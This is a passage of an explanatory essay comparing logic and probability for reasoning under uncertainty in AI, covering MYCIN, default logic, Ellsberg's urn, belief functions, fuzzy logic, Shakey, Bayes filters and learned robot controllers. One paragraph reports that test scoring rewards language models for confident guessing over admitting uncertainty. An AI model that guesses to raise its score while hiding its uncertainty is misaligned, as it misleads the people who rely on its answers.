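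The definition also conflicts with the rule for combining factors, as *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out. Suppose two symptoms are independent, both in patients with a disease and in patients without it, and each alone raises the probability of the disease from 0.2 to 0.8. Each symptom then has a factor of 0.75, and the combination rule gives a joint factor of 0.94. By Bayes' rule, the two symptoms together raise the probability to 0.985. This removes 98% of the doubt, so the joint factor should be 0.98 under the definition.

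Heckerman found a definition that does fit the combination rule. Under this definition, a factor of 0.5 means that the evidence is twice as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, and 0.9 means that it is ten times as probable. In general, a ratio of λ above 1 corresponds to a factor of (λ − 1)/λ. Two independent pieces of evidence with ratios of 2 and 10 have a joint ratio of 20, which corresponds to 0.95, the same factor the rule gave for the two telephone calls. Certainty factors therefore reduce to probabilities plus independence assumptions that their users never stated and that are rarely true. MYCIN performed well anyway, and Adams thinks this was probably because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple.

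By 1985 AI had so many schemes of this kind that the defenders of probability felt outnumbered. Parsons (2009), in *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence*, recalls that a group who thought their views weren't getting a fair hearing founded a conference that year. Cheeseman published his defence of probability the same year, and argued that most of the objections came from thinking of probabilities as frequencies. A doctor would then need records of many patients with exactly the same symptoms, whereas if probabilities are degrees of belief, she can fill the gaps with an assumption. Cheeseman recommended maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow and treats things as independent unless there is information connecting them. When predictions based on this assumption fail, they show that some information was missing.

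He also answered an argument made by MYCIN's designers. One of their experts agreed that three observations made streptococcus 70% probable, but was uneasy about concluding that they made it 30% probable that the organism was something else, because they were not evidence against streptococcus. Cheeseman replied that the expert's unease was unsurprising, because the designers had ignored the prior and so misrepresented the situation. If streptococcus had a probability of 0.01 before the observations, the probability of something else fell from 0.99 to 0.3, so the evidence strongly favours streptococcus whether the result is stated as a 70% probability of streptococcus or a 30% probability of something else.

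Cheeseman's position was narrower than his slogan that probability is all that is needed. He wrote that practical reasoning usually combines the two, using logic to find the possibilities and probability to weigh them. He was also willing to treat nearly certain statements as certain, because logic is easier to use.

### Default logic

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, developed an exact theory of conclusions that an agent may later have to withdraw. A default rule has a condition, a consistency check and a conclusion. For example, if x is a bird, and x flying is consistent with what the agent believes, the agent concludes that x flies.

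Suppose an agent learns only that Tweety is a bird. Nothing it knows contradicts the statement that Tweety flies, so it concludes that she does. It then learns that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies. It can now deduce that Tweety doesn't fly, so it withdraws its earlier conclusion. It keeps the rule that birds normally fly and can still apply it to other birds. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic because an extra premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in deduction.

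The result is less clear if the rule about penguins is also a default, such as "penguins usually don't fly". Both rules then apply to Tweety, and whichever one the agent uses first blocks the other. In Reiter's logic, the agent can end up with either of two sets of conclusions, known as extensions. Many later systems add a principle of specificity, under which the rule about penguins takes priority because penguins are one kind of bird.

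Preferring the more specific rule doesn't resolve every conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives the standard example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually aren't, but neither group contains the other, so neither rule is more specific. A sceptical reasoner draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist, while a credulous one treats either conclusion as permissible and may choose between them on other grounds.

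Suppose we add that pacifists and non-pacifists alike tend to be interested in politics. Nixon then seems to be interested in politics whether or not he is a pacifist, although each argument for this depends on a disputed step. John Horty advises accepting such conclusions when they are valuable compared with the harm of being wrong. This is sensible, but a reasoner who follows it is already weighing the value of a conclusion against the harm of error, as in decision theory.

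An agent often needs to do this weighing before it acts on a default. Suppose a delivery robot believes by default that the lift works. Going to a broken lift would delay it by ten minutes, and using the ramp instead would always delay it by two. It should head for the lift only if the probability of a breakdown is below 20%, and it can't tell whether that is so from "the lift usually works".

### Defaults as very high probabilities

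Probabilistic reasoning is also non-monotonic. *A Semantic Approach to Non-Monotonic Conditionals* calls conditional probability the oldest and most widely respected example of it. The probability that Tweety flies can be 0.99 given that she is a bird and 0 given that she is a penguin. Cheeseman therefore wanted to replace "birds fly unless proved otherwise" with "most birds fly".

Ernest Adams built a logic on the uncertainty-sum theorem, and Judea Pearl later applied Adams's ideas to AI. They made the connection exact by reading "birds usually fly" as meaning that the probability of flying, given that something is a bird, is very close to 1. A conclusion follows from a set of such rules if we can make its probability as close to 1 as we like by making the probabilities in the rules close enough to 1.

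Suppose that birds fly, penguins are birds and penguins don't fly, each with a conditional probability of at least 0.99. At most 1% of penguins are then not birds, and at most 1% fly, so at least 98% are flightless birds. The probability that something doesn't fly, given that it is both a penguin and a bird, is therefore at least 0.98. If each rule's probability were at least 0.999, this lower bound would rise to 0.998. The penguin rule overrides the bird rule without a separate principle of specificity. The rules don't conflict, because at most 1% of birds are flightless and so only about 1% of birds can be penguins.

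Similar arguments support a core set of principles that most logicians in the field accept, so this part of default reasoning reduces to probability. For example, the principles imply that if birds usually fly and usually have wings, then birds with wings usually fly.

But people also use defaults to reach conclusions that don't follow on this reading. A default reasoner who is told that Tweety is a red bird concludes that she flies, because nothing contradicts it. A high probability that birds fly doesn't justify this. If one bird in a thousand is red, 99% of birds could fly even though no red bird does. It also doesn't follow that penguins have wings just because birds usually do, since penguins are exceptional in not flying and might be exceptional in this way too. These conclusions require the further assumption that a property makes no difference unless there is reason to think it does.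 Maximum entropy is one way to make this assumption within probability theory.

The reading also requires rules to be almost certain, but everyday rules are less certain. If a conclusion needs twenty rules of thumb, each with a probability of 0.95, the uncertainty-sum theorem guarantees only that its probability is at least zero. Finally, some defaults don't describe how often something is true. For example, a court presumes that a defendant is innocent until the prosecution proves otherwise, even if most defendants are guilty. This presumption is a convention about what to do without proof, and a probability could not replace it.

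### Ellsberg's urn and ranges of probability

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion that nobody tells you. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg asked people to consider bets like these on the colour of one ball:

| Bet | Wins £100 on | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 1/3 |
| 2 | black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| 3 | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
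| 4 | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. No single probability distribution fits both choices. Someone who prefers bet 1 because it is more likely to win must think red more probable than black. If she prefers bet 4 for the same reason, she must think "black or yellow" more probable than "red or yellow", and therefore black more probable than red.

The choices make sense for someone who considers a range of probabilities and compares the bets by their worst cases. Bet 1 has a 1/3 chance of winning, while bet 2 might have no chance. Bet 4 has a 2/3 chance, while bet 3 might have only a 1/3 chance. Theories of imprecise probability represent such an agent by a set of probability distributions, here one for each possible number of black balls.

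Peter Walley, whose 1991 book Lindley admired, interpreted the ends of the range as prices. The lower probability is the highest price at which the agent will buy a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which she will sell one. For a ticket on red, both prices are 33 pence. For a ticket on black, an agent who knows only the contents of the urn will pay nothing and won't sell for less than 67 pence. She won't trade at any price in between, and a bookmaker can't make a Dutch book against her.

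The idea predates the urn example. Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, trace it to Boole, who saw that incomplete information yields limits on a probability rather than a single value. If two statements have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that both are true lies between 0.7 and 0.8. In Edgington's match analogy, these limits are the smallest possible overlap of the two matches and the length of the shorter one. A Bayesian who needs one number has to assume something about how the statements are related, while an agent with imprecise probabilities can keep the whole interval.

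Imprecise probability generalizes ordinary probability, which is the special case of a set with one member. One drawback of the extra freedom is that learning something can make an agent less certain, whatever she learns. Suppose you toss a fair coin and, without looking at it, draw a ball from a second urn, which contains black and yellow balls in an unknown proportion. Your probability of heads is 1/2, and your probability of black is anywhere from 0 to 1. A friend now tells you that either the coin is heads and the ball black, or the coin is tails and the ball yellow. Heads is now as probable as black was, so its probability is anywhere from 0 to 1. The range would have widened in the same way if your friend had said that heads went with yellow or tails with black. An agent who judges bets by their worst case would pay up to 50 pence for a £1 ticket on heads before hearing from the friend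 and nothing afterwards, so she might even pay not to be told.

Another drawback is indecision. In 2010, Adam Elga described two bets. One wins $15 if a statement is true and loses $10 if it is false, and the other does the reverse. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. But an agent whose probability for the statement ranges from 0 to 1 may reject each bet when it is offered, because each is a bad bet under some probabilities in that range. She can avoid this by planning ahead if she knows both bets are coming, but embodied agents often don't know this.

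Very wide sets of priors can also prevent learning. If an agent's set includes every prior strictly between 0 and 1 for some hypothesis, her range stays as wide as before however much evidence she collects, because some priors are so close to 0 or 1 that the evidence hardly changes them. To learn, she has to exclude some priors at the start, and deciding which to exclude is a milder version of the precise Bayesian's problem of choosing a single prior.

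### Probabilities of probabilities

Bayesians reply that one number is enough for a bet, and that a probability distribution over possible probabilities can express everything else. Cheeseman illustrates this with a black box that prints decimal digits. Before seeing any digits, you assign a probability of 0.1 to the next one being a 7. After 10,000 digits in which each has appeared about equally often, you still assign 0.1, but now you don't expect further digits to change your mind. He measures this difference by the spread of your distribution over the box's long-run frequency of 7s, which is large at first and falls to about 0.003. He says the spread can affect a decision only if you could gather more evidence first.

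Jaynes formalized the idea. For each number p, he imagines a statement that would lead anyone who learned it to give a proposition A a probability of p. The agent spreads her credence over these statements, and her credence in A is the average of the p values, weighted by her credence in each statement. If her credence is spread widely, new evidence can easily shift that average.

In Ellsberg's urn, a Bayesian might regard every number of black balls from 0 to 60 as equally probable. Black and red then each have a probability of 1/3, so she is indifferent between bets 1 and 2 and between bets 3 and 4. Suppose she can count the balls before choosing between red and black. She will bet on black if there are more than 30 black balls and on red otherwise, which raises her chance of winning from 33.3% to 41.8%. The count is therefore worth about £8.47 to her. If she had known from the start that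 there were exactly 30 black balls, counting would have been worth nothing. A Bayesian can thus distinguish a known proportion from an unknown one whenever the difference affects what she can learn.

However, the value of the count depends on her distribution over the possible urns. If she thinks instead that someone chose the colour of each of the 60 balls by tossing a coin, black still has a probability of 1/3, but the number of black balls is probably close to 30 and the count is worth only about £1.71. The description of the urn favours neither assumption. Cheeseman notes a similar difficulty with a ship lost in the Atlantic, since treating equal areas as equally probable conflicts with treating equal ranges of latitude as equally probable. He answers that background knowledge settles such questions in real problems. When it doesn't, an agent that keeps both distributions at least records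 that the count could be worth anything from £1.71 to £8.47.

If people who choose bets 1 and 4 care only about money, a Bayesian must say that they are irrational. A defender of imprecise probability can say that avoiding the unknown is a reasonable attitude to risk, though someone with this attitude will sometimes turn down bets that a Bayesian would take.

### Belief functions

A porter tells a delivery robot that the lift is out of order. The robot's records show that 80% of the porter's messages are trustworthy and the rest are worthless as evidence. A robot with ordinary credences that is 80% sure the lift is broken must be 20% sure that it works. But the porter's message gives the robot no reason to think the lift works, and the remaining 20% is only the chance that the message is worthless as evidence.

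Glenn Shafer developed the theory of belief functions in the 1970s from work by Arthur Dempster. It allows the robot to leave the 20% uncommitted, so the robot's degree of belief is 0.8 that the lift is broken and 0 that it works. Shafer (1985), in *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence*, finds arguments of this kind in the work of George Hooper and James Bernoulli, who both worked before Thomas Bayes. Pearl has described such a degree of belief as the probability that the evidence proves the statement, so the theory combines probability with deduction.

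Now a second porter, whose messages are trustworthy 60% of the time, independently reports that the lift is broken. The robot learns nothing only if both messages are untrustworthy, which has probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so its belief that the lift is broken rises to 0.92. MYCIN used the same arithmetic to combine certainty factors.

If the second porter says instead that the lift works, the messages can't both be trustworthy. Dempster's rule of combination discards that possibility, which had a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and divides the rest by the remaining 0.52:

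- only the first message is trustworthy: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, which becomes 0.62
- only the second is trustworthy: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which becomes 0.23
- neither is: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which becomes 0.15

The robot's belief is 0.62 that the lift is broken and 0.23 that it works, with 0.15 uncommitted.

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, objected that Dempster's rule can give absurd results. In his example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and 1% sure that it is a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure of concussion and 1% sure of a tumour. Each rules out the other's main diagnosis, which leaves a tumour as the only one they both consider possible. The rule therefore makes a tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

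This alarming result arises mostly because each doctor assigns zero to one of the diagnoses. A Bayesian with equal priors for the three diagnoses who treated the two opinions as independent evidence would multiply the same numbers and also become certain of a tumour. If the robot's designers allow a 10% chance that each doctor's opinion is worthless, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 0.47 each and a tumour about 0.01. Zadeh's example is therefore a good argument for Cromwell's rule, but a weaker one against belief functions in particular.

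A more general difficulty is how to use background frequencies. Suppose the lift breaks down on one day in 20, and an untrustworthy porter is equally likely to say that it is broken or that it works. By Bayes' rule, the first porter's message raises the probability of a breakdown from 0.05 to only 0.32, far below 0.8. If the robot adds the breakdown record as further evidence, Dempster's rule gives 0.21, which matches Bayes' rule only if an untrustworthy porter always reports a breakdown. Belief functions are useful when nobody knows how an untrustworthy source behaves, but a robot that does know should use the information. Belief functions generalize probability as a way to represent uncertainty, since a belief of 0.8 with 0.2 uncommitted corresponds to a probability range from 0.8 to 1, but Dempster's rule is an alternative to Bayes' rule for combining evidence and agrees with it in special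 cases.

### Degrees of truth

All these methods treat statements as either true or false. But "it is raining" is neither clearly true nor clearly false in a faint drizzle, even to someone who can see every drop. In fuzzy logic, such a statement can be partly true, to a degree between 0 and 1. The degree of "not A" is usually 1 minus that of A, and the degree of "A and B" is usually the smaller of the degrees of A and B. So if "it is raining" is half true, "it is raining and it is not raining" is also half true.

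Fuzzy and probabilistic approaches both use numbers from 0 to 1, but Hosni and Landes give a short proof that the numbers can't mean the same thing. This contradicts Cheeseman's argument in *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning* (1985) that fuzzy approaches represent uncertainty exactly as the corresponding probabilistic ones do. In most logics with degrees of truth, the degrees of A and B determine the degree of "A and B". If probabilities worked that way, "heads and heads" would be as probable as "heads and not heads" for a fair coin, since landing heads and not landing heads each have a probability of 1/2. But the first has a probability of 1/2 and the second has a probability of 0.

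In 2024 Richard Ngo used degrees of truth in a broader argument against Bayesian epistemology. He argues that most of what people believe is only roughly true. Someone who says that a shop is 500 metres away is usually right in one sense and wrong in another. General relativity can't be exactly true, because it conflicts with quantum mechanics, but it would be absurd to call it simply false. It is closer to the truth than Newton's theory, which is closer than Aristotle's. Ngo doesn't defend fuzzy logic as it stands, and says that as far as he knows it isn't very directly useful.

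Ngo therefore thinks that people should reason with models instead of separate statements. For example, "the Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and it is exactly true that every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre. But it seems ridiculous to conclude that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre, because that would mean there are no mountains. If we treat the sphere as a model, we can say that all points on its surface are equally far from the centre, and separately that the model is good enough for astronomy but useless for finding somewhere to ski. Ngo sees Bayesian reasoning as a special case, suited to problems in which people have already constructed all the relevant hypotheses and just one of them is exactly true.

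John Wentworth, another AI researcher, replied that degrees of truth hide what is interesting about these examples. The error in "500 metres away" is a distance, so it makes more sense to measure it in metres than in degrees of truth. Words like "large" have several interpretations, and listeners use the context to choose one. He thinks a Bayesian can represent this with a variable for what the speaker means, and can remain uncertain about it even after learning every physical fact. He compares this variable to the temperature in a simple model of a gas, which the speeds of all the particles determine very closely but not perfectly.

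Ngo answered with the example of a friend who says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. If she has never thought about whether she would still be right if people had uploaded their minds to computers, or had all frozen themselves for later revival, there may be no fact about what she meant. Ngo later added that vagueness and uncertainty follow different laws. If Wentworth gave "the Earth is a sphere" a credence between 0.8 and 0.9 because it is vague what counts as a sphere, he would have to give the same credence to the claim that all points on the Earth's surface are equally far from its center, which is plainly false.

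Wentworth's remark about units answers this well. "The Earth is a sphere to within 1%" is true, and so is the conclusion that all points on its surface are equally far from its centre to within 1%. The trouble comes from dropping the margin of error halfway through the argument. We can treat scientific theories similarly. An astronomer can be certain that Newton's theory is not exactly true and still be almost certain that it will predict the start of the next eclipse to within a minute.

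This is usually enough for an agent that has to act. The woman with the umbrella needs credences about how much water will fall and a view of how unpleasant each amount would be. She doesn't need to decide whether drizzle counts as rain. She can choose well without degrees of truth, which measure something other than credence and so neither replace probability nor reduce to it. Ngo's point about models is stronger, because Bayes' rule can't compare theories that nobody has devised yet.

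### Uncertainty that may not be probabilistic at all

In 2017 Tarek Besold and colleagues argued against the exclusive claim. They hold that probability cannot handle some kinds of uncertainty, however much data and computing power an agent has. One of their examples is a listener working out what situation a speaker intends to describe, which they model with logic programming. Another is an agent whose norms change with its circumstances, which they model by combining a logic of norms with a neural network.

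Their models show that logic can handle such cases, but it is harder to show that probability can't. A Bayesian can assign probabilities to what a speaker means, as Wentworth suggests, provided she can list the possible meanings. When she can't, she is missing hypotheses, the same problem the astronomer had with the green cheese.

Norms are a better example. Suppose a hospital robot must deliver medicine by noon and must not enter a ward during the doctors' rounds. At five to twelve the rounds are still going on. The robot knows all the relevant facts but has no way to decide which rule takes priority. A Bayesian could assign utilities to being late and to interrupting, or could estimate which rule the hospital would want the robot to follow. Both are possible, so the example doesn't prove that probability fails in principle. But the hospital could also give the robot a default with an exception,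 such as that the rule about rounds takes priority unless the medicine is urgent. The robot can follow this default without any numbers, and the nurses can read and change it.

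## What robots and AI systems have used

Engineers have had to choose between these methods since they began building mobile robots, so their robots are evidence of which methods work, and weaker evidence of which are correct. A robot that assumes every door is open will do well in a building where nobody closes the doors, but its success is no reason to make that assumption elsewhere. Still, the claim that agents should reason only with probability is partly about what works, so a robot that works without probability can count against it, although no robot could refute Cox's theorem.

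### A robot that planned in sentences

From 1966 to 1972, the Stanford Research Institute experimented with Shakey, a rack of electronics on wheels with a television camera, a range-finder and wire whiskers that detected collisions. Shakey's model of the world was a list of statements in predicate logic. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) gives examples that specify where the robot is, which rooms a door joins and whether the door is open. Statements could also express general facts, such as that nothing is in two places at once, or incomplete knowledge, such as that a box is in one of two rooms.

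Suppose Shakey is in room 1 and has to fetch a box from room 2. Its planning program, STRIPS, worked like this:

1. It tries to prove from the model that a box is in room 1, and fails.
2. It looks for an action whose effects would let it finish the proof, and finds "push the box through the door into room 1". Shakey can do this only if it is in the room with the box.
3. It can't prove that Shakey is in room 2, so it looks for an action that would put it there. It finds "go through the door", which the model shows is possible now.
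4. It works out what the model would be after Shakey goes through the door, proves that Shakey could then push the box, and works out the model after the push. From that model it can prove that a box is in room 1.

The plan is to go through the door and push the box back. The model lists the door as leading from room 1 to room 2. STRIPS uses a general rule that every door works both ways to deduce that the door also leads back, so the model doesn't have to list both directions.

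### What an action leaves unchanged

Deducing the model after an action is surprisingly hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes a red object in a house that someone paints blue and then moves to the garden. If the only rules are that painting an object gives it the new colour and moving it gives it the new position, one can deduce that the object ends up in the garden, but not that it is still blue. The rules don't exclude the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

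A designer could fix this by adding statements that moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting it doesn't change its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a system with 20 actions and 50 properties would need nearly 1,000 such statements. McCarthy and Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969.

An earlier planner by Cordell Green treated the whole plan as one long proof, so it needed extra statements of what each action leaves unchanged. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) avoided them by giving each action a list of statements to delete and a list to add. When Shakey goes through the door, the planner deletes "Shakey is in room 1", adds "Shakey is in room 2", and keeps everything else. They acknowledged that this step is not deduction, calling it "a special extra-logical mechanism". So even Shakey, the standard example of a logical robot, used deduction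 only to answer questions about one state of the world at a time.

Logicians have used relatives of default logic to state the assumption that things stay as they were, while allowing for exceptions such as an object changing color when it is moved into a pot of paint. The Encyclopedia describes this technical problem as more or less solved, but describes philosophers as still divided over the wider problem of how a robot could ever know that it has revised every belief an action affects. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard should also change its belief about where the spoon in the cup is, but if it has a very large memory, it can't check everything it believes each time it moves.

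According to Williams College's *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics*, the 1969 version of the robot Shakey carried out its plans without checking whether each step had worked. Almost all of its longer plans failed because of slipping wheels, measurement errors and similar problems. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) describes how the 1971 version could detect that a step had gone wrong and plan again from there. Its routine for going through a door was a short table of conditions and actions. If Shakey was in front of an open door, it went through. If it was only near one, it lined itself up, and if it didn't know whether the door was open, it took a picture. Shakey did the first action in the table whose condition was met, then started again from the top.

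Shakey stored estimates of the error in its recorded position, and it used the dark baseboards along the walls to correct that position. But its designers kept the error estimates separate from the positions to make planning easier, so its planner, STRIPS, treated the positions as exact. They also painted the blocks, controlled the lighting and chose floor tiles without visible markings, but Shakey still sometimes mistook the texture of the tiles for an obstacle. Feigenbaum doubts that Shakey travelled a kilometre in total.

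### The Bayes filter

The usual remedy for slipping wheels and false readings is now the Bayes filter, which keeps a credence for every state the robot might be in and updates it after each action and each reading. The University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 03*, from a robotics course, applies it to a robot looking at a door through a poor camera. If the door is open, the camera reports "open" with a probability of 0.6. If it is closed, the camera still reports "open" with a probability of 0.2. The robot starts with a credence of 0.5 that the door is open. When the camera reports "open", the robot multiplies each credence by the probability of that report:

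- open: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30
- closed: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

The robot then divides each product by the total, 0.40, so its credence that the door is open rises to 0.75. After a second "open" report, the products are 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 and 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and the credence rises to 0.9. The robot doesn't have to store the first report, because the 0.75 already reflects it. This keeps the calculation short however long the robot has been running.

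The second step assumes that the two reports err independently, and not because of the same glare on the lens.

Actions need a prediction step, which averages over the states the robot might have been in before:

P(state now) = the sum, over earlier states, of P(state now | action, earlier state) × P(earlier state).

In the Chicago example, the robot can push the door. A push opens a closed door with a probability of 0.8 and leaves an open door open. If the robot's credence that the door is open is 0.9 before it pushes, its new credence is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98, so it becomes more confident without making a new observation.

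Driving usually makes a robot less certain of its position, and sensing can make it more certain again. Suppose a robot tries to roll forward a metre at a time, but one time in five its wheels slip and it stays where it is. After two attempts, the probability that it has gone two metres is 0.64, that it has gone one is 0.32, and that it hasn't moved is 0.04. Its sensor then reports a doorway, and the map shows one only at the two-metre mark. If the sensor reports a doorway 90% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't, the probability that the robot has gone two metres rises to 0.94.

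The filter doesn't remove the frame problem. Its designer still has to specify what each action leaves unchanged, for example by giving a probability of 1 to an open door staying open when the robot does nothing. But she can also allow for a 10% chance each minute that somebody else opens or closes the door. A credence of 0.9 that the door is open then falls to 0.82 after a minute and approaches 0.5 if the robot doesn't look again. Under the STRIPS rule, "the door is open" would have stayed in the model unchanged until something removed it.

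### A desert race

In 2005 Stanley, a driverless car built by a Stanford University team, won a Mojave Desert race organized by the US defence research agency DARPA. It had five laser range-finders on its roof, tilted down to scan the ground ahead. A simple way to find obstacles is to mark a patch of ground as blocked whenever two nearby laser points differ in height by more than 15 centimetres. Thrun reports in *Stanley* that this method marked 12.6% of the drivable ground as an obstacle, enough to force the car off the road. These false obstacles came from errors of less than half a degree in the car's estimate of its own tilt. At 30 metres, an error of half a degree changes the measured height by about 26 centimetres.

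The team noticed that the false height differences were larger when more time had passed between the two laser scans, so they treated each difference as uncertain, with a variance that grew in proportion to that time. The car then tested how probable it was that the difference exceeded the limit. The team tuned the limit and the other parameters by having a person drive over clear ground. The software labeled the strip under the car as drivable and the strips on either side as obstacles, and kept the settings that separated them best.

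On separate test data, the share of drivable ground that the car wrongly marked as an obstacle fell from 12.6% to 0.002%. A program could achieve that by never reporting an obstacle at all, so it matters that the share of off-road ground marked as an obstacle hardly changed, going from 22.6% to 22.0%. (It was never near 100% because much of the desert beside the road is flat too.)

This is about the best kind of evidence a robot can provide, because the car and the lasers were the same in both tests. It shows that modelling sensor errors can help a great deal. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from probability, because the team introduced the probabilistic test and the tuning together. The probabilistic test also produced a map with only three labels, "drivable", "occupied" and "unknown", and a simple automaton with a fixed list of modes governed the car's general behaviour.

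In *Probabilistic robotic logic programming with hybrid Boolean and Bayesian inference*, Post (2023) objects that nearly all robots turn probabilities into yes-or-no answers at some point and then discard the probabilities. For example, a robot that assigns a 75% probability to each of three doors on its route being open might record all three as open and set off, although the probability that it can get through is only about 0.42 if the doors are independent. Post proposes replacing the logic gates in a robot's program with small probabilistic tables that give the usual answers when the inputs are certain and pass the uncertainty along when they aren't. The robot must still choose a definite action in the end, so its designers have to decide how early to discard the probabilities.

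### Probability as a way to write programs

In *Bayesian Robot Programming* (2004), Lebeltel, Bessière and colleagues tried to write a robot's entire program as a probability distribution. The programmer lists the relevant variables, specifies which depend directly on which, and leaves some of the numbers for the robot to learn from data. To decide what to do, the robot calculates the probability of each motor command given its current sensor readings.

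Lebeltel and colleagues' largest example was a night watchman, a small wheeled robot that patrolled, sounded an alarm when it detected movement, put out fires by blowing on them and returned to its base. It used 41 variables: 33 for what it sensed, five for internal states such as whether it was at its base, and three for its outputs. They ran it for 10 hours a day over three days at a science fair and found it very robust. But they didn't compare it with a conventionally programmed watchman, and they left open whether the method would scale to practical robots.

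The watchman picks a command at random according to the probabilities, which is not what decision theory recommends. For example, if it gives a probability of 0.7 to left being correct and 0.3 to right, it turns left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time. If these probabilities are accurate, it chooses correctly 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while always turning left would be correct 70% of the time. The robot still worked well at the fair because the task was forgiving enough for a poor rule to succeed.

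The group starts from the premise that every model of a real phenomenon leaves something out. The omitted causes make the robot's observations differ from the model's predictions, and learning turns these differences into probabilities. If nothing were left out, every probability would be 0 or 1, as in ordinary logic. The *Probability* page on the group's website describes the theory as both an alternative to logic and an extension of it, on the grounds that logic is restricted to complete and certain information.

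Shakey is a counterexample to half of that claim, because predicate logic can express incomplete information such as "The box is in one of these two rooms", even if it can't make one room more likely than the other. The word "alternative" is also too strong for a method whose own software simplifies its formulas symbolically before calculating anything. Another page on the site, CNRS's *Cox theorem*, is more careful and makes its case for probability conditional on the theorem's postulates, which three successful days at a science fair do not make more acceptable.

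### Robots with neither

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought it was a mistake to search for a better model of the world. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes robots he built from simple activities that run side by side, each connecting sensing directly to movement. One of them, Allen, had three layers. The lowest steered it away from anything its sonar detected nearby. The second made it wander by choosing a new random heading every ten seconds or so, and the third made it look for distant places and head for them. Allen had no list of statements, no planner and no probabilities. Brooks reports that robots of this kind operated without supervision in ordinary offices that had not been repainted to suit them.

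These robots are the clearest counterexample to the exclusive claim. They moved around a busy office without hitting people, which is the kind of task an embodied agent has to do, and they did not calculate credences to do it.

A defender of probability could reply that Allen behaves as if it had credences, since the distance at which it turns away from a wall fits some estimate of its sonar's errors and some view of how bad a collision would be. But one can describe a thermostat in the same way, so the description is no evidence that Allen uses probability. A better reply is that Allen doesn't reason at all, so a claim about reasoning doesn't apply to it. This reply limits the exclusive claim to agents that have to reason, and leaves open how often they have to.

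Robots probably need internal representations when the relevant facts are out of sight. Brooks's robot Allen could not have worked out that the box it needed was in the next room and that it should push the box from behind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who sympathized with Brooks, thought such robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem". Brooks was less extreme than his title *Intelligence without Representation* suggests. A historical study of the same name quotes his protest that he rejected traditional AI representations and explicit goals but allowed partial models of the world. By the time Brooks wrote *New Approaches to Robotics*, work in this style included representations, plans and goals, though not in their traditional central role.

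### Learned controllers

Many recent robots get their behaviour from training. A vision-language-action model, for example, is a neural network trained to turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into motor commands, without its designers writing rules or a model of the kitchen.

Some of these networks give a probability to each possible command, but that probability isn't a credence about the world. If the people who demonstrated the task went round a chair on the left 60% of the time, the network may give "left" 0.6 and "right" 0.4, even though an agent with good credences would be nearly certain that both ways are clear. The training also doesn't force the numbers to be coherent.

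One can still test whether a controller is well calibrated, for example whether it succeeds in about 80% of the tasks in which its confidence is 0.8. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) compared the confidence of such controllers with their success. They found no conflict between task performance and calibration. Confidence was often most reliable after the robot had made some progress, and averaging it over several rewordings of the same instruction improved calibration. The last result counts against the hope that training produces coherence by itself. "Pick up the cup" and "lift the cup" describe the same task here, so a coherent agent would be equally confident with either, and averaging would change nothing.

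*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) analyses how tests can reward language models for guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a credence of 0.3 in its best guess has an expected score of 0.3 if it guesses and 0 if it says "I don't know", so training for high scores rewards guessing. If a wrong answer lost half a point, the expected score for guessing would be 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05, and the model would do better to say "I don't know". The scoring rule therefore affects whether a system's answers show how uncertain it is, much as the choice of penalty mattered in the accuracy argument.

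Driverless taxis have the longest public record of any such machine. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) gives the company's results for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But in the same month, California barred them from freeways because several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions.

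A system can perform well on average and still fail badly in unusual situations. Suppose a car is 99% confident in each of 10,000 manoeuvres and fails in 100 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. If 20 of the manoeuvres were at road closures and it failed in all 20, its confidence there was worthless, and the average hides this. Lee's warning that any model of traffic is incomplete applies to trained networks as much as to proofs, since a network's training data contain few examples of patrol cars parked across a freeway. Waymo's record is strong evidence that a machine can drive more safely than people in the conditions it usually meets. It can't settle a dispute between logic and probability, because the cars combine learned networks with maps, several kinds of sensor and other software, and nobody has published a comparison that separates their contributions.

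### Proofs that one program finds and another checks

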